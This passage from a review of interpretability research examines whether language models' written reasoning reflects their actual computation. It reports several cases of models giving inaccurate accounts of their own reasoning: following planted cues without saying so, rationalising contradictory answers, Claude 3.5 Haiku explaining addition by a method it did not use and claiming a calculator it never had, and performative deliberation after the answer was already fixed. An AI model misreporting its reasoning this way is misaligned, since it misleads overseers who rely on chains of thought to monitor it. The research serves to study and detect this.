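Earlier errors, which leave more steps to build on them, also led to wrong answers more often. Corrupting a step a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for a step three quarters of the way through.

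### Which steps look important and which are

Instead of corrupting steps, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step changed the likely outcome. They stopped a model after every step and had it finish the problem 50 times from that point. If *V* is the share of continuations that reach the original answer before a step, and *Q* is the share afterwards, the importance of the step is

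*Q* − *V*.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, but this did not change the outcome. It later wrote a similar sentence, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point. This led it to find the mistake, and the share of continuations reaching the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like this were rare. For the smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights and its reasoning mode turned off, about 1.8% of steps in the test problems shifted the outcome by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues also tried to find these steps from the text alone. Language models did this poorly until they were specially trained for it, and even then they improved mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

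| Among the 0.5% of steps ranked most important | Actually important | Best achievable, given noise in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Responses with a right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

So a reader who thinks one sentence in a correct solution must have been the breakthrough will often be wrong. The good result for wrong answers may partly reflect an easy rule of thumb, which is to pick the sentence that gives the final answer, since these responses often went wrong there.

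A step can have zero importance even if the model needs it to reach the answer. Suppose a model always derives D from C in the worked example and then always reaches F. Its chance of success is 100% before and after it writes "D", so that step has zero importance, but the model might fail if someone deleted D. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating logical expressions. Researchers can use resampling to find where the outcome was in doubt, but they need editing to find which text the model needs.

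Turning on the reasoning mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to be right at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. The same limitation applies here, because each continuation includes all the steps still to be written. A model that did all its forward chaining correctly in the written response would also have a high chance of success at the first step.

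The method works well alongside planted cues. Du and colleagues asked the small Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode on, to judge 100 moral dilemmas. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With a cue that suggested an answer, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Even the sentence that mentioned the cue often did not change the likely outcome, so a model can disclose a hint in a chain of thought that contributes almost nothing to its answer.

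### How a model learns to skip its own steps

In large models, nobody controls how the training data connected written steps to answers. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small three-layer transformers on arithmetic chains in which they could. Each chain has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

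The numbers wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. A model can get the last number by working out 18 − 19 from the middle expression, which Wang and colleagues call *stepwise* reasoning, or by working out 2 × 9 − 19 from the problem and ignoring the middle expression, which they call *skip-step* reasoning. Both methods give the same output on correct chains, so you can't tell from the text which one the model used.

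Changing the middle expression can distinguish a stepwise model from a skip-step model. If the experimenter replaces 18 with 50, a stepwise model calculates 50 − 19 and answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96. The experimenter can predict the exact answer each method will give, unlike when corrupting steps in ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues varied how often the training data contained a wrong number in the problem or in the middle expression, but always kept the final answer right for the original problem. When 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle expressions contain a wrong number, the stepwise method, which computes the answer from the middle expression, gets about 90% of the training answers right. The skip-step method, which computes the answer directly from the problem, gets about 99% right, so training rewards the model for ignoring the middle expression.

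When the middle expressions in the training data had few errors, the models reasoned stepwise, even where skipping would have fitted the data slightly better. Above a certain error rate, they switched sharply to skipping. Wang and colleagues attribute the late switch to a bias toward simple rules, since stepwise reasoning needs one operation and skipping needs two. When the researchers lengthened the problem so that skipping needed three operations, the models switched at a higher error rate.

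The switch also took time. In the run with 1% and 10% errors, the model first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise. It then entered an uncertain phase, in which it spread its prediction almost evenly over all possible answers whenever the problem and the middle expression disagreed. Finally, it learned to skip. Wang and colleagues see the uncertain phase as an early form of self-checking. When both parts of the data contained 10% errors, the model stayed in that phase.

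The experiment shows how ordinary training, with no reward for deception, can produce written steps that look right but didn't produce the answer. It also suggests that clean records from a solver, like those in joint training, are a good basis for faithful steps. However, the chains have only one intermediate step, and a three-layer network can do both operations without writing anything. A network can skip the written steps only when it can compute the answer directly, so skipping is harder in a deep proof. Wang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, which current reasoning models rely on.

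### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

All of these methods add something artificial to the prompt or the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead looked for rationalisation in ordinary questions, using changes such as reversing a comparison, which Hase and Potts (2026) call naturalistic in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. At least one answer must be wrong, so if each comes with a plausible argument, at least one argument defends a false conclusion.

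A single contradiction could be an ordinary mistake. If a model answered each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would contradict itself on 9.5% of pairs, answering "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both. The evidence for rationalisation is a consistent bias, where the model keeps giving the same answer to both versions and cites different facts to support it. Something other than those facts then seems to be deciding the answer.

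Arcuschin and colleagues found this sort of unfaithful reasoning in only a relatively small percentage of responses. Even a low rate can matter when a program has a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keeps the most convincing result. If the rate were 0.5%, for example, a thousand attempts would contain about five rationalised arguments, and the program might be more likely to keep one of those.

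### Training models to disclose what affected them

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not train a model to disclose what influenced that answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Asking for more faithful reasoning helps somewhat, but Hase and Potts got much better results by rewarding such reasoning.

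Their method checks whether the chain of thought lets a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. For planted cues, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, and then the same question without it.
2. A second language model reads the chain of thought from the first attempt and predicts the answer from the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain of thought to state how the cue affected it, until the second model predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
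4. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The reward doesn't penalise following the cue. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to judge whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion and gave the same verdict, but justified it on other grounds without stating that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered that the act wasn't wrong.

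Hase and Potts measured the effect with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the second model detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly finds that a cue didn't. A model that always reported an influence would score zero, because it would be wrong in every case without one. Across four datasets, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

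Rewriting the chains of thought was also faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, reaching a score of 78% in two hours instead of more than ten. It scored 81% on types of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning.

The improvement was much smaller for cues that discourage an answer, such as a fake comment that marks an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues that recommend an answer rose from 34% to 72% in the same experiment. This suggests that the improvement came partly from learning to recognise a certain kind of cue and report following it, rather than from a general ability to report what affected the model's answers.

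Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about different things. This training made the predictions only about 2 points more accurate, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers instead of better explanations.

Rule problems would allow a stricter version of this test, because a solver can compute how each change should affect the answer. If the only proof of F uses A→E, deleting that rule must change the answer of any model that relies on the proof. RuleTaker, which gave no reasons, failed to change its answer in 19% of such cases. If a reasoning model wrote out the right proof but kept its answer after the deletion, that would show its answer didn't depend on the rule it had cited.

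## What analysis of network internals shows

Deleting a rule and checking whether the answer changes can show that the answer depends on the rule, but not how the network used the rule to reach it. To find out, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In networks small enough to analyze in detail, they have found backward chaining and traces of forward chaining. In larger models, they have found cases where the model's computation differs from its written explanation.

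### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some fact about a problem from the network's activations. In the worked example, a researcher could use a probe to test whether the network has registered that D is provable. She would collect the activations at the token "D" from thousands of problems, label each problem by whether D is provable, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that information. Most probes are linear, meaning they only take a weighted sum of the activations, so they can do little reasoning of their own.

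The network may not use everything that a probe can read. For example, a probe could probably also read from the activations that the statement is called D rather than Q, which has no bearing on whether it is provable. To test whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers *intervene* by changing some activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two problems with different answers and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the output moves towards the first problem's answer, that component carries information the answer depends on.

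*Causal scrubbing* tests a more exact claim about what information a component carries. Suppose the claim is that a component records only whether D is provable. The researcher replaces the component's activations with those from another problem in which D is also provable, or also unprovable. If the claim is right, the network should perform as well as before.

### A small network that chains backward

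Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, used all three methods on a transformer with 6 layers and 1.2 million weights. Each problem lists the edges of a random tree with 16 nodes, then names the root and a goal node at the end of a branch. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. Each edge works like a rule with one premise. The first step is usually the hardest, because the network must pick the right branch before it has written anything. The network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

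Suppose the edges are R→P, R→S, P→Q, P→T and Q→G, with root R and goal G. The network has to choose between P and S.

| Layer | Step | Nodes stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy each edge's first node to the position of its second node; copy the goal to the last position | G |
| 2 | Find the edge that ends in G | G, Q |
| 3 | Find the edge that ends in Q | G, Q, P |
| 4 | Find the edge that ends in P | G, Q, P, R |

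The search has reached the root through P, so the network outputs P. This is backward chaining at one level per layer. Since the first layer only prepares the edges, a network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges, which is five here.

Linear probes confirmed that layer 1 does this preparation. Before layer 1, a probe trained to identify which edge a node belonged to scored only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. After layer 1, it scored 1.00 at the position of the edge's second node.

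The causal test concerns the climb. If the explanation is right, the attention head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal. (An attention head is a unit that moves information between tokens, and this network has one per layer.) Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

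(*L*<sub>swapped</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>) / (*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>),

where each *L* is an average error: with the swapped outputs, for a network that gives every answer the same probability, and for the original network. The result is 1 if the swap does no harm. For paths of up to five edges, it was close to 1.

### What the network does beyond five edges

On longer paths, the swap test still worked for the first four layers but failed for the last two. Brinkmann and colleagues found two other mechanisms there.

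The network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with ones from other trees, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges, barely changed on paths of five, and fell on longer ones. The network therefore needs the stored paths only when the main climb does not cover the whole path.

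The other mechanism is a shortcut in which the last two layers identify the current node's children and favour those that have children themselves. If the goal is several steps away, the next node can't be a dead end, so this rules out some wrong choices. It works well here because a long path leaves few of the 16 nodes for side branches. It would help much less in a larger tree, where wrong branches also continue for several steps.

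The network's high accuracy thus comes partly from a guess that works well on small trees. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. They do not claim that language models solve such problems the same way.

### One rule in larger language models

*A Implies B* (2024) examines three general language models: Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the model is asked about C. It has to write a short proof, which should begin with "A". To get that first letter right, it must find the relevant rule and fact before it writes anything.

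The researchers changed the question from C to E, so that the proof should begin with "D", and patched attention heads one at a time to find which ones carried the difference between the two questions. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma, they found 13 such heads, of four kinds. They then let these 13 work normally and fixed all other heads at their activations from the question about E. In the table, 1 means that the model favours the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means that it favours the answer to the other question just as strongly.

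| Kind of head | Where a typical one directs its attention | Score without this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule | Over 85% on the conclusion of the relevant rule | −0.97 |
| Moves the rule's information to where the answer begins | About 50% on the letter in the question | −0.40 |
| Finds the fact | About 60% on the sentence with the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Picks the letter | About 80% on the letter that starts the proof | −1.11 |

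With all 13 heads, the score was 0.94, so these heads carry nearly all of the question's influence on the answer. Other heads may still perform computations that are the same for both questions, such as processing the sentences, because holding their activations fixed would not disrupt those computations.

The steps go from question to rule to fact, as in backward chaining. All three models also do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. But each problem needs only one rule, so the experiment can't show whether the same heads would go on to a second rule if the first rule's premise were not a fact.

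The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on the task. These were almost always right, while the language models wrote a correct proof in only 70 to 86% of cases. But the three-layer transformers' computation was harder to divide into steps. A linear probe could already read part of the answer after the second layer, and the same components handled the facts and wrote the proof.

### Traces of forward chaining

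Vompa and Tammet probed the networks they had trained to resist shortcuts. A network's representation of information tends to rotate from one layer to the next, so a probe that works on one layer often fails on another. They calculated these rotations and undid them, which let them read each layer in terms of the network's own output without training a probe to recognise provable statements.

They applied the method to every token in the problem and compared the results with a solver's. On problems no deeper than those in training, readings from networks with more layers agreed better with the solver across the whole problem. In the worked example, such a network would mark C, D and E as provable as well as F. Forward chaining would leave marks like these, whereas a plain backward search wouldn't mark statements unrelated to the query.

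The readings for the query itself suggest a second method. In the 8-layer network, when every rule had one premise, the right answer became readable after about log₂(d) layers, where d is the proof depth, as path doubling would produce. With three premises per rule, it became readable only after d layers, as in plain forward chaining. Accuracy on problems of depth 5 follows a similar pattern.

| Layers | One premise per rule | Three premises per rule |
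|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

Four layers can't complete five rounds of forward chaining if each layer does one round, but they are enough to join single-premise rules into longer ones. However, these problems came from the generator used for training, so statistical features may account for part of the scores. Joining rules also can't explain all of the readings, because combining A→B with B→C gives A→C without marking B as provable. Vompa and Tammet suspect that the networks use something between forward chaining and joining rules.

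### Why one direction might win

The direction in which a network searches probably depends on the problems and the training. In a tree, every node has only one parent, so a search from the goal never has to choose, while a search from the root faces a choice at each fork. Horn problems with several premises per rule favour forward chaining, because the network only has to mark each statement as proved or not, and it can keep that mark wherever the statement appears. A backward search has to keep track of several open goals at once, along with the rules they belong to.

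In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. A rule that comes before the question therefore can't be processed using the question, and any search from the query has to happen at later tokens. Vompa and Tammet's networks don't have this restriction because every token can draw on all the others. A general language model also processes a lot of text whose consequences nobody will ask about, so deriving them all in advance would rarely improve its predictions. This may explain why the models in *A Implies B* didn't start reasoning until they reached the question.

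Finally, joint training gave Vompa and Tammet's networks practice in forward chaining, so the traces may not show what the networks would have learned without it. None of these experiments changed one factor while holding the others fixed, so these explanations are all conjectures. Training one network on forward records and an identical one on backward records would be a direct test.

### A flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

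Researchers can read the marks in Vompa and Tammet's networks, but no intervention has shown that later layers use them. Such a test is difficult because a network may represent a fact such as "D is provable" across many activations. To change only that fact, a researcher needs a mapping between the activations and the steps of the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this mapping can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Vompa and Tammet point out that this includes networks that can't solve the task. The early activations still contain the whole problem, for example, so a sufficiently complicated mapping could extract the rules from them, do the forward chaining itself and output that D is provable, even if the network does no forward chaining.

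Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. The swap test on the tree network avoids the difficulty because it moves a head's complete output from one problem to another without fitting a mapping, so backward chaining in the small network is the best-supported of these findings.

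### Explanations that don't match the calculation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated the model's feed-forward parts with 30 million *features*, most of them inactive on any given text. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. The researchers graphed which features strengthen which others on a particular prompt, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

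For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate fact, which appears nowhere in the text, therefore helps determine the answer.

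In another case, the model had to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the model was asked how it got this answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but to add through weight changes that made its answers more accurate.

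This explanation came after the answer, so the model could not have used it as a scratchpad. The news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a case from the same research in which the model wrote its steps before its answer. The model received a harder problem and a suggested answer to check. It wrote a chain of thought that supported a wrong solution, and the graph showed that it had worked backward from the suggestion. For example, if the last step is to multiply some number by 5 and the suggested answer is 4, working backward gives 0.8 for that number, whatever its real value. When it had no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed only a guess.

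A reader of Anthropic's forum post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared this with how the model writes rhymes. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and suppressing them changed the line's last word. In both cases, the model settles on an ending and then writes towards it. Backward chaining also starts from the conclusion, so this is harmless in a proof if every step is valid, but not if the model makes up a premise to reach the ending.

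These cases show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Their method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. This is a serious gap for rule problems, where finding the right premise is much of the task. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is from 2024 and is not a reasoning model.

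### Answers that are readable before the text gives them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured frequencies in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judge whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

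On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor matched them only later. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, with zero meaning that they rose at the same rate.

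| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the text *performative* when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer can already be read from its internals. On a question about what "New World Order" meant, for example, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to one answer from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. By their measure, R1 hardly does this on the harder questions, while GPT-OSS still does to some extent. However, the measure ignores any constant lead the probe has over the monitor, and the probe stayed somewhat ahead even on GPQA Diamond.

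Smaller model size had a similar effect to greater difficulty. For a version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy began near chance even on MMLU, so the smaller model apparently had to work out in writing answers that the full model could recall.

The text after an early answer may still be useful, because the model might be checking a first guess that is usually right. In a question about Python, the probe's top prediction was an answer that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Such corrections are uncommon enough that stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

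Boppana and colleagues also write that moments of doubt or sudden insight in the text occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts, but their counts are less clear-cut. R1 wrote 0.020 such moments per step in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout and 0.045 in the others, so a written "wait" is weak evidence that the answer was still undecided. These moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

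An ordinary linear probe on a single token failed at this task, but a probe that used a weighted combination of the activations of all the tokens so far succeeded. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present. A more flexible probe, however, may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The forced answers are a useful check on this, because they came from the model and showed the same pattern.

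### What happens to an injected error

When a model recovers from a corrupted step, its output alone doesn't show how far the error spread. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) traced the error's effect through the activations of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The model had to judge whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They defined a "safety direction" as the difference between its average activations for unsafe and safe requests, and measured how closely the activations at each step of the chain of thought pointed in that direction.

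Li and colleagues inserted a flawed step halfway through a chain of reasoning. When the error didn't change the verdict, the activations shifted briefly and then returned to normal. When it did, the shift lasted for several steps. This difference is partly built into the design, because they had sorted the cases by whether the error affected the output. The brief shift is more informative, since it suggests that the model processed the error rather than skipping it. The model could then have rejected the error or just stopped using it, and measuring activations along a single direction can't show which.

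### Reasoning steps that never become text

Some experimental models don't write out their intermediate steps. A *latent reasoning model* takes the list of numbers that its last layer produces and feeds it back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, in networks with up to about a billion weights. Each model had six of these hidden steps.

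Models that reason in hidden steps gave almost the same answers on two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and the similar ProsQA, when researchers removed all six steps. Earlier work had described these steps as a parallel search through the rules. Coconut, a method that uses hidden steps, had raised a small GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA from 76% to 98%. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one network to answer both with and without hidden steps, it did equally well either way. The improvement must have come from training on worked solutions, much as joint training improved the direct answers of Vompa and Tammet's networks.

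School mathematics problems did require the hidden steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered many of them with a search that is itself a form of forward chaining. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The search works as follows:

1. Find the whole number that each hidden step most resembles, such as 30, 40 or 70.
2. Look for a calculation that produces it from numbers in the problem or from earlier steps, such as 10 × 3 = 30.
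3. Change one of the inputs in the problem. With 4 crosswords, the hidden 30 should become 40.
4. Link the calculations that pass this test into a chain that ends in the answer.

For GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the search found a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It found chains much less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing chain suggests the answer may be wrong.

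The tests show that when the problem changes, the hidden numbers change as the recovered calculation predicts. They don't show that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. Showing this would require changing the hidden steps directly, such as by replacing the 30 with a 40 and checking whether the answer changes from 70 to 80. Both methods train the model on written solutions, which may be why its hidden steps resemble them. A model that learned to reason this way without such solutions could be much harder to interpret.
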